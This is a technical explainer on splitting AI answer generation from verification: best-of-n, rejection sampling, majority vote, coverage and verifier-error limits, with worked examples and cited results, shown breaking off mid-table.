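# Dividing Optimization Work Between a Generating Model and a Separate Verifier

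## What does it mean to separate generating from checking?

Many AI systems produce an answer in two stages. A language model, the generator, writes several candidate answers to the same question. A second process, the verifier, then examines the candidates and picks one to give the user. This works because a language model draws each successive piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so ten runs on one question can give ten different answers, some right and some wrong. The system is graded only on the answer the verifier picks, even if one of the other nine was better.

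Generating and checking are separate roles, but one model can fill both by writing answers and then judging them under different instructions. Separating the roles means extra computation can go into either generating more candidates or choosing better among them. A good final answer depends on both, since the generator has to produce a good candidate and the checker has to select it.

### Verifiers and selection rules

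In programming, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the candidate code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. In formal mathematics, it is a proof checker such as Lean, a program that checks mechanically that every step of a proof follows from what came before. Other fields rarely have an equivalent check to run. Developers can then train a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and a candidate and returns a score, or they can prompt an ordinary language model to judge the candidate. Prompting needs no training, but V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, observe that prompted judges often do worse than fine-tuned ones on reasoning benchmarks. Developers can also write rules by hand, but these are brittle. For example, a rule that compares strings will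 treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

These verifiers differ in how much an acceptance proves. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is valid for the statement as formalised. A program can pass every test in a suite and still fail on an untested input, and a reward model can give a wrong answer a high score. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats a sound, general verifier as the exception. A few domains have test suites, proof assistants or answer keys, but in most, the available verifiers score a proxy for correctness.

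A selection rule turns the verifier's judgments into a returned answer. Best-of-n draws a fixed number n of candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling draws candidates until the verifier accepts one, then returns it, so an easy question may need only one draw. Majority vote uses no verifier. It ignores the reasoning, counts the final answers and returns the most frequent one.

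Papers use these names loosely. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) use "rejection sampling" to mean drawing 4, 16 or 64 answers and keeping the one that a reward model ranks highest, which is best-of-n. In a mixed case, the system draws a fixed number of candidates, but the verifier only accepts or rejects each one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses a common way to finish, which is to return one of the accepted candidates at random and count the problem as failed if there are none.

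### Where the practice came from

In an early version, the generating model ranked its own outputs. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, described "sample-and-rank", in which Google's chatbot Meena generated 20 replies and returned the one to which Meena itself assigned the highest probability. Later that year, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported using reward models trained on human preferences to select from up to 2,048 summaries. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied the idea to school mathematics. They drew 100 solutions per problem and trained a second model to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. With this verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion that answered once. They kept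 the two models separate because the generator's solutions began to look alike after more than two passes over the training data, which leaves a verifier little to choose from, though they thought one combined model was possible in principle. At the end of 2021, Nakano and colleagues found that people preferred the best of 64 answers to an unselected answer from the same model 68% of the time.

By 2026, researchers had applied the same division of labour to research mathematics. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) describes an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each, with Lean checking the proofs. A basic agent that only alternated between generating and checking solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. Google DeepMind (2026) built Aletheia, a mathematics agent whose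 verifier uses ordinary language to look for flaws in candidate solutions. Aletheia can also report that it has failed to solve a problem, which DeepMind says made researchers more efficient.

### Success as a product of two probabilities

For the system to return a correct answer, a correct candidate has to exist and the system has to pick it. Iyengar writes this as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the system picks a correct one, given that one exists)

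This is an identity and needs no assumption about the generator or the verifier, because no verifier can pick a correct candidate from a pool that has none. The first factor is coverage, or pass@n, the probability that at least one of n candidates is correct. Coverage rises with n and does not depend on the verifier. The second factor depends on both the verifier and the pool. If nine in ten candidates are correct, even a verifier that picks at random will usually return a correct one. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of a good verifier, and judging the verifier requires fixed points of comparison.

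The lower baseline is a random pick. If a single draw is correct with probability p, a candidate chosen at random from n draws is also correct with probability p, so drawing more candidates doesn't help. With p = 25% and four independent draws, coverage (the chance that at least one candidate is correct) is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. When the pool does contain a correct candidate, a random pick finds one about 37% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 25% again.

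The upper bound is an oracle, an imaginary verifier that always recognises a correct candidate. It makes the second factor 1, so success equals coverage. No selector can do better, since selecting adds no new answers to the pool.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave an early measurement of both points in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample each, and 77.5% with 100 samples per problem and an oracle to choose among them. They also tried a low-compute substitute for a verifier, returning the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model, and solved 44.5%. In terms of the identity, this raised the second factor from 49% for a random pick to 57%, compared with 100% for the oracle. In a test on the related model Codex-12B, choosing by the sum of the log-probabilities instead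 of the average could do slightly worse than choosing at random. Log-probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens can only lower the sum, and the rule favors short programs.

Real verifiers fall along this range, which *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) turns into a scale for experiments on code. The lowest verifier accepts everything. Artificial verifiers built to reject roughly 25, 50 or 75% of wrong programs rank above it, along with filters made from a benchmark's public or private tests. The oracle at the top combines the public and private tests. Even this oracle is a finite test suite, and in most experiments "oracle" means only agreement with whatever decides the final grade.

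### Four candidates for one problem

Suppose a teacher buys 5 packs of 12 pencils and gives 2 to each of 23 pupils. How many are left? The generator writes four solutions. The verifier is a small program that recomputes each line of arithmetic and accepts a solution if every line is right.

| Candidate | Working | Answer | Correct? | Arithmetic checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 12 = 60; 23 × 2 = 46; 60 − 46 = 14 | 14 | yes | accepts |
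| B | 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 23 = 37 | 37 | no | accepts |
| C | 12 × 5 = 60; 60 − 23 = 37 | 37 | no | accepts |
| D | 5 × 12 = 60; 23 × 2 = 44; 60 − 44 = 16 | 16 | no | rejects |

One candidate, A, is correct, so the first factor is 1 and the result depends only on the second. A random pick returns A one time in four. Majority vote returns 37 every time, because two candidates mistakenly gave each pupil one pencil. The arithmetic checker removes D, so a random choice among the other three is right one time in three. The oracle returns A.

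The verifier catches calculation errors but cannot catch a misread question. Its true positive rate, the share of correct candidates it accepts, is 1 out of 1. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong candidates it accepts, is 2 out of 3. Selection depends on the ratio of the first rate to the second, called the likelihood ratio, which is 1.5 here. A verifier that accepted all four candidates would have both rates at 1 and a ratio of 1, so choosing among the candidates it accepted would be the same as picking at random.

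Now suppose a prompted language model replaces the checker and scores the solutions out of ten, giving 8 to A, 9 to B, 7 to C and 2 to D. These scores are informative on average, since the correct solution gets 8 and the wrong ones average 6. But best-of-4 picks the highest-scoring solution, so it returns B. A single wrong solution scored above the correct one is enough to make it return a wrong answer.

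Four candidates are too few to estimate either rate. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared two verifiers with the official grading on 14,440 candidate programs. The tests published with each problem matched the official verdict for 93% of the programs, while tests generated by a language model matched it for only 53%.

### The baseline a verifier has to beat

Beating a random pick is a low bar, because a majority vote often does so using only the candidates themselves. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the vote for language models. Taking the most frequent answer among 40 samples from Google's PaLM raised accuracy on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no further training and no second model. The idea is that different correct lines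 of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. The method requires final answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. A plain vote is therefore of little use for code, since two correct programs are rarely identical as text.

Voting is also limited because it returns the generator's most common answer. When that answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to return it. Iyengar shows how large the effect can be on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answers correctly in 27% of single attempts. Voting levels off near 43%, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, reaches 98%.

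This suggests where a verifier can be worth using, and Korman (2026) tested it directly in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*. Korman trained a verifier that scores how likely a candidate's reasoning is, given its final answer. The generator, a small 0.6-billion-parameter model, wrote 32 candidates per problem. Korman kept only the problems with both right and wrong candidates, because every selector does equally well on the others. The table shows the share of problems on which each selector returned a correct answer. In Countdown, the second task, the solver has to combine four given numbers to reach a target number.

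| Selector | GSM8K, correct candidates in the minority | GSM8K, in the majority | Countdown, in the minority | Countdown, in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 21.7% | 84.8% | 19.6% | 81.6% |
| Majority vote | 19.3% | 99.7% | 38.8% | 99.1% |
| Verifier | 38.3% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 99.5% |

Almost all of the verifier's advantage comes from problems on which most candidates are wrong. Where most are right, the vote is close to perfect, and on GSM8K the verifier threw away seven points. The two effects nearly cancel there: over all the mixed GSM8K problems the verifier scored 76.5% and the vote 75.4%, a difference within the noise. The Countdown result looks much better but means less in practice, because a few lines of code can evaluate an arithmetic expression and would serve as an oracle. (The vote gets 38.8% on the Countdown problems where correct candidates are in the minority,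 and not zero, because a correct answer with less than half the votes still wins when the wrong ones scatter.)

Hu compared selectors for code, where voting is of little use, on pools of five programs that Qwen3.6-35B, a 2026 model, generated for problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The first candidate serves as a random pick. The third column shows how much of the gap between the first candidate and the oracle each selector closed. The last column shows how many wrong first candidates each selector replaced with right ones, and how many right ones it replaced with wrong ones.

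| Selector | Solved | Share of the gap | Repaired / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 72.3% | 0% | – |
| Language model of another family or size | 74.3% | 17% | 175 / 118 |
| Generated tests | 75.0% | 23% | 80 / 2 |
| Language model of the same family | 75.8% | 30% | 199 / 98 |
| Public tests | 80.5% | 69% | 235 / 0 |
| Oracle | 84.1% | 100% | 339 / 0 |

The public tests performed best by a wide margin, though Hu treats them as a partial oracle because an audit for overlap with the grading tests covered only 50 of the 1,055 problems. The language-model judges found many of the recoverable programs but lost half or more of that gain by replacing programs that were already correct. The generated tests caused almost no such losses, partly because at least one candidate passed them in only 36% of cases, and in the rest the system defaulted to the first candidate.

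On hard MATH problems, where voting is possible, the same kinds of judge scored lower than the vote, the same-family model by 3.2 points and the other by 1.9. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, both judges scored lower than always taking the first candidate. All five candidates gave the same letter in 88% of the GPQA pools, and an oracle would have gained only three points.

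## How much can selection gain if the verifier never errs?

On GPQA, an error-free verifier gained only three points, because the generator's five answers rarely differed. The most that selection can add therefore depends on the generator. If answers are either right or wrong, the highest accuracy such a verifier can reach is coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. Selection is limited by the quality of the best candidate in the pool when answers vary in quality, as summaries do.

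### Coverage on one problem

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent draw. All n draws fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Solve rate p | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

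When each draw has a small probability p of being correct, about 1/p draws give a 63% chance of at least one correct candidate, and 3/p draws give 95%. Selection adds little on easy problems and needs thousands of draws on very hard ones. With ten draws, the gain over a single draw peaks at about 70 percentage points, on problems that the generator solves 23% of the time.

### Why coverage grows more slowly on a benchmark

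Benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so putting the average solve rate into the formula overstates coverage. Suppose a generator solves half the problems 54% of the time and never solves the rest, for an average of 27%. Ten draws solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so coverage is about 50%. If every problem had a solve rate of 27%, coverage would be 96%. The difference arises because extra draws add nothing once a problem has a correct candidate in the pool.

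Llama-3-8B-Instruct also averages 27% on MATH. Iyengar calculates from the solve rate measured for each problem that ten draws give 61% coverage. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample, so perfect coverage of the other 84 would give only 66%.

After n draws, the problems still without a correct candidate are mostly those with solve rates below about 1/n. How fast coverage grows therefore depends on how many very hard problems the benchmark contains. Iyengar proves that if the density of solve rates near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). This is much slower than the exponential fall in the chance of failure on each problem. For example, if solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then α = 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(n + 1), or 9% after ten draws. If α = 0.5, a hundred times as many draws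 reduce the unsolved share only tenfold.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the coverage of then-current models with up to 10,000 draws per problem. In the table, CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite is a set of real issues to fix in open-source software. The single-draw figure for Llama comes from Iyengar.

| Generator | Benchmark | Coverage, 1 draw | Coverage, many draws |
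|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 27% | 98.4% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |

On SWE-bench Lite, with the software's own tests as the verifier, DeepSeek's model solved more problems when given 250 attempts per problem than the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%.

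Brown and colleagues found that the formula c ≈ exp(a·kᵇ) describes most of their coverage curves, where c is coverage, k is the number of draws, and a and b are fitted constants. When b is negative and coverage is close to 100%, the unsolved share is approximately −a·kᵇ, a power law in k. The fit was loose for some curves, especially those for competition problems stated in Lean.

Iyengar has since tested such curves as forecasts. A power law fitted to 32 draws per problem predicted coverage at up to 8,192 draws with an average error of 2.6 points. In a separate test, Iyengar treated 175 software-engineering systems as 175 attempts at the same issues. The power law overestimated coverage at the largest pool sizes, because there were some issues that no system solved.

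Ordinary selection rules recover little of this extra coverage. Between 100 and 10,000 draws on MATH, Llama's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, slightly below Iyengar's figure for the vote. On the additional problems Llama solved, perhaps one draw in a thousand was correct. An answer that rare cannot win a vote, and a reward model can select it only by scoring it above almost a thousand wrong ones.

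### How researchers measure coverage

Estimating coverage at k draws from a single set of k draws gives a noisy result. Brown and colleagues use a formula from the Codex paper instead. They draw a larger number N, count the C correct candidates, and compute the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

With N = 10, C = 2 and k = 5, the subset formula gives 78%. Putting the observed solve rate of 20% into the single-problem formula gives 67%. That shortcut underestimates coverage on average, while the subset formula is unbiased.

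Coverage can also overstate what a verifier could achieve by checking the reasoning, because an oracle with an answer key accepts lucky guesses. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that more than 90% used valid reasoning, even on problems that the model rarely solved. This is good evidence that few of that model's correct answers on school mathematics were lucky guesses. It is weaker support for the 57% coverage that the much smaller Pythia-160M reached on MATH, where many answers are small whole numbers that a model could hit by chance.

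The answer key can be wrong too. Llama-3-70B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at one GSM8K problem without producing the listed answer, which turned out to be incorrect.

### Problems that the generator never solves

If a generator never solves 10% of the problems, coverage cannot exceed 90%, no matter how many draws it makes or which verifier checks them. A language model that gives every text some positive probability will eventually write any solution, but if it succeeds once per million draws, 10,000 draws have only about a 1% chance of including a success. Within a realistic budget, that problem is out of reach until someone improves the generator, gives it better tools or feedback, or adds another generator.

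Adding another generator helps if it can solve different problems. Suppose generator A solves half the problems 50% of the time and never solves the rest. Ten draws from A give 50% coverage. Generator B is equally accurate, and we replace five of A's draws with five from B:

- If B solves exactly the problems that A cannot, coverage rises to 97%.
- If B solves a random half of the problems, it rises to 73%.
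- If B solves the same problems as A, it stays at 50%.

Real generators tend towards the last case. Iyengar finds that the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems are correlated at 0.80. On 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, mixing the two models would add 5 points, but it added only 1.6. Across the pairs Iyengar tested, assuming independence overstated the gain by up to about 7 points.

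Iyengar also derives an exact condition for mixing under a perfect verifier. Moving some draws from A to B raises coverage only if B does better than A on the problems A is still likely to fail after using the whole budget. B's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much adding it will help. A weaker model can help if it solves some of those problems, and a stronger one adds little if it solves only problems that A already covers.

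Even a large and varied pool leaves some problems unsolved. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software issues, and 26 of them went unresolved by all 175 systems in Iyengar's pool. A perfect selector with access to every submission would therefore resolve only 94.8% of the issues. Another 67 were each resolved by fewer than 5% of the systems, so a selector with a smaller pool would often miss those as well.

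### The best of n graded answers

Many answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong. Suppose the quality of a generator's answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the verifier's score is exactly that quality. The best of n draws falls below a value x only if all n do, so its distribution function is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the distribution function of a single standardised draw. Its mean, in standard deviations above the generator's average, is

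∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density. This comes to 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The first ten draws gain almost as much as the next 990 add.

The gain is also proportional to σ. If σ is 5 points on a 100-point scale, the best of 100 answers is about 12.5 points better than average, compared with about 2.5 points if σ is 1 point.

The gain also depends on the shape of the distribution, especially how often the generator produces exceptionally good answers. If quality follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the gains at the same three values of n are 1.93, 4.19 and 6.49 standard deviations. Still, the normal distribution seems to be a good guide for reward models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a scaling law by treating responses as independent normal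 draws. The law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a proxy for true quality.

Another common measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people or a judge prefer the selected answer to a fresh, unselected one. The n candidates and the fresh answer are n + 1 draws from the same source, each equally likely to be the best, so without ties the selected answer wins with probability n/(n + 1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is the upper limit. For n = 64 it is 98.5%, compared with the 68% that WebGPT achieved with a learned reward model and human judges, who do not always agree with one another. The win rate also understates the gains from large n. Going from 100 to 1,000 draws raises the limit only from 99.0% to 99.9%,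 while the selected answer's average quality still rises by 0.73σ when quality is normally distributed.

### How far selection moves the generator

Selection changes the distribution of answers users see, and researchers measure the size of that change with the KL divergence. For each returned answer, they divide its probability under best-of-n by its probability under the generator and take the logarithm, then average over returned answers. A value of zero means that selection did not change the distribution. Further training also shifts the distribution, so researchers can use the same measure to compare it with best-of-n.

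To calculate it, replace each answer's score with its percentile u among the generator's answers, running from 0 to 1. A single draw has a uniform percentile, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence between the two is

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. Once n is large, multiplying the number of draws by ten adds only about 2.3 nats to the KL.

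For several years papers, including *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a generator has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, each with probability 1/2. Even if best-of-n always returned the right answer, it would only double that answer's probability, so KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

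The formula fails here because many candidates tie. It is accurate when every answer has a distinct score and the generator is unlikely to write the same answer twice in n draws, which is realistic for long texts scored by a reward model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the proof to a wider class of rewards and gave conditions under which the formula is exact. But if the score is only right or wrong, ties are common even among long solutions. A perfect verifier then at most restricts the generator to its correct answers, so KL cannot exceed log(1/p).

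### A limit on the gain for a given KL

KL also limits how much quality can improve. Aouad and colleagues give a short proof. For any function f of the answer, a standard inequality states that its average after selection is at most KL plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ before selection. Let f be t times the answer's quality above the generator's mean, where t is any positive number. For normally distributed quality, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

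gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL)

Mroueh proves the same bound for any sub-Gaussian reward, meaning one whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The table compares the bound with the gains calculated above.

| n | KL from the formula | Bound σ√(2·KL) | Expected gain, normal quality | Share of the bound |
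|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 nats | 1.67σ | 1.54σ | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 2.69σ | 2.51σ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 3.44σ | 3.24σ | 94% |

The bound holds at all three values and is fairly tight. It applies to any way of shifting the generator's distribution, including reinforcement learning, so if quality is normally distributed, no method could beat best-of-n by much at the same KL. Mroueh notes that a generator with a heavier upper tail can exceed the bound, though a better algorithm cannot, and the exponential gains above do exceed the figures in the table.

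Best-of-n is not always this close to optimal. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers, where best-of-n falls well short of the optimal trade-off between reward and KL until n reaches about 50. The paper's alternative picks a candidate at random, favoring those with higher scores, which gives finer control over how far the output distribution moves from the original model's.

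*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards lie between zero and a maximum R, as they do for right-or-wrong answers, the gain is at most R√(KL/2). With R = 1 and the generator that is right half the time, ten draws raise accuracy by almost 50 points, and the bound with the true KL is 59 points. With the KL formula instead, the bound is 84 points, which is valid but not useful because accuracy can rise by only 50. Coverage is therefore the better limit to calculate for such answers.

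### Where near-exact verifiers exist

Software tests come close to an error-free verifier on some tasks, but their results can still be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. On CodeContests, they ran the tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed, in some cases because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. A generator can therefore solve such a problem and still get no credit. Wrong programs can also pass the tests, which further lowers the limit on selection.

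Proof checkers are much closer to exact. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a checker is a small piece of verified code that rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. Bad proofs therefore waste only computation, and the success rate nearly equals coverage.

This lets people trust proofs too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof runs to 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean could check that each step was valid, but not that the final theorem was the intended one. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

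Writing the right statement is harder for software, where no standard library defines what a program should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that has historically taken experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs that testers use to feed unusual inputs to the libraries. They establish that these programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not establish that a library computes the right result, so an image decoder that turned every picture upside down could satisfy the same specification.

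## How do accept-or-reject errors limit the gain?

Most verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. On a given question, the verifier accepts a share T of the correct candidates (its true positive rate) and a share F of the wrong ones (its false positive rate). If the candidates are drawn independently, these rates and the generator's accuracy p determine how much the verifier can improve accuracy.

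### What an acceptance is worth

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A candidate with a 30% chance of being right has odds of 3 to 7. By Bayes' rule, an acceptance multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, T/F. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, the ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 9 to 7, and an accepted candidate has a 9 in 16, or 56.25%, chance of being right.

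Counting outcomes gives the same answer. Each draw has three possible results:

- The candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it, with probability pT = 0.27.
- The candidate is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − p)F = 0.21.
- The verifier rejects the candidate, with probability 0.52.

The total chance of an acceptance is s = pT + (1 − p)F = 0.48, and the share of acceptances that are correct is

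precision ceiling = pT/s

This is a ceiling because further draws produce more accepted candidates without changing the share of them that are correct. It depends on T and F only through their ratio:

| Generator accuracy p | T/F = 1 | T/F = 3 | T/F = 10 | T/F = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 56% | 81% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% | 99% |
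| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |

In the top row, a generator that solves a problem 1% of the time almost certainly produces a correct answer in 1,000 draws, but a verifier with a ratio of 10 returns a correct one only 9% of the time. Prompted judges can have much lower ratios. Iyengar reports that eight language-model judges accepted, on average, 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. That is a ratio of 1.8, which would raise a generator's accuracy from 50% to about 65%.

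Low values of T and F do not by themselves lower the ceiling. A strict verifier with T = 0.09 and F = 0.03 has the same ceiling as the one above, but finding a candidate it accepts takes ten times as many draws.

### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as the verifier's precision minus the generator's single-sample accuracy. For a single question, this is

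verifier gain = pT/s − p = p(1 − p)(T − F)/s

The gain in the example is 26 percentage points. The gain is zero when T = F, because an acceptance then carries no information, and when p is 0 or 1, because the candidates are all wrong or all right. If T is below F, filtering makes the answers worse. For a given likelihood ratio T/F, the gain peaks at p = 1/(1 + √(T/F)). A ratio of 3 helps most at an accuracy of 37%, where it adds 27 points, and a ratio of 100 helps most at 9%, where it adds 82.

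Estimating verifier gain takes only one round of verification and no resampling. To test whether it predicts real improvements, Lu and colleagues ran rejection sampling with 144 generator-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher verifier gain did improve more. The correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three, which is expected because verifier gain describes the limit as the number of attempts grows.

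A correlation shows that the measure ranks pairs well, but the measure can still misestimate the size of the gain, because precision over a whole benchmark gives easy problems too much weight. Suppose the generator solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 throughout. Of the accepted candidates, 75% are correct, which suggests a gain of 25 points over the average accuracy of 50%. But 70% of those candidates come from the easy half. Rejection sampling returns one answer per problem, so both halves count equally. Its accuracy approaches 96% on the easy half and 25% on the hard half, which averages to 61%, a gain of only 11 points.

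### Success after n draws

With a limited number of draws, the verifier may accept nothing. All n candidates fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. If we count that as a failure, then

success = (pT/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the precision ceiling and the second is the chance of at least one acceptance. Iyengar proves this formula for a system that draws n candidates and returns a random accepted one. It also holds for rejection sampling that stops after at most n draws, because the first accepted candidate is as likely to be right as any other accepted one.

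| Draws | Filter, nothing accepted counts as failure | Filter with random fallback | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 41% | 43% | 51% |
| 4 | 52% | 53% | 76% |
| 8 | 56% | 56% | 94% |
| Limit | 56.25% | 56.25% | 100% |

With one draw, the filter does worse than no verifier. There is no second candidate to replace a wrong answer, but the filter still rejects a tenth of the right ones, so the success rate falls from p to pT. Iyengar measured this loss on SWE-bench Verified, where a language model judged patches written by a software agent. Filtering a single attempt reduced the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, so the judge must have rejected about 23% of the correct patches.

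The remedy is to return a random candidate when the verifier accepts none. This adds p(1 − T)(1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹ to the success rate, which at n = 1 equals the p(1 − T) lost to the filter. Lu and colleagues used an equivalent rule, keeping the last attempt if the verifier had rejected all ten. In the example, the fallback adds less than half a percentage point by the fourth draw, because the verifier rarely rejects every candidate.

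Whether to fall back depends on how much trouble a wrong answer causes. With one draw, the plain filter returns a wrong answer 21% of the time and nothing 52% of the time, while the fallback returns a wrong answer 70% of the time. Someone who has to check the output by hand, or who might use it unchecked, could well prefer the filter.

If F is very small, the ceiling hardly matters until the number of draws is large. Iyengar shows that false acceptances reduce success by at most n(1 − p)F, compared with a verifier that has the same T and never accepts a wrong answer. With F = 0.1% and ten draws, the loss is at most one percentage point. On a problem that the generator solves once in a thousand draws, the same verifier accepts right and wrong answers about equally often, so success levels off near 50% however long the search runs.

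### Unit tests and the cost of a wrong program

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), an early study of this ceiling, used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. It used the tests published with each problem as the verifier, and a much larger hidden set of tests to check whether a program was correct. One problem was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded every number down to an integer, and it passed the published tests because they contained only integers.

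Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then measured the share of passing programs that were correct, which is the precision ceiling. For several of the weaker models, this ceiling was lower than the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, so no number of attempts would have let them match it. A weak generator can match one answer from a strong generator only if its precision ceiling is at least as high as the strong generator's accuracy.

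Weaker models had lower ceilings because they submit many more wrong programs for each right one. This outweighs the fact, confirmed by later work, that stronger models' wrong programs pass fixed tests more often. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. Iyengar has since run 80,403 programs on CodeContests and found a similar concentration. On most problems no wrong programs passed the public tests, but on a few a large share did. Better tests for those few problems would therefore raise the ceiling more than additional sampling would.

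The number of attempts also matters when wrong answers are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as 1 and no answer as 0, and subtracted between 0 and 8 for a wrong program that passed the tests. They did not penalize computation. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted.

The best limit on attempts is finite because a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. The tests accept something within a few attempts on the easy ones, and an acceptance on the problems that remain is more likely to be false. On a single problem, the best limit should be either zero or infinity, because each draw is independent and an acceptance on the hundredth is as reliable as one on the first.

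Stroebl and colleagues capture this in a small model with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The generator is right 87% of the time on the easy 58% of problems and 13% of the time on the hard 42%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results for each attempt, as shares of all problems:

| Attempt | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program |
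|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
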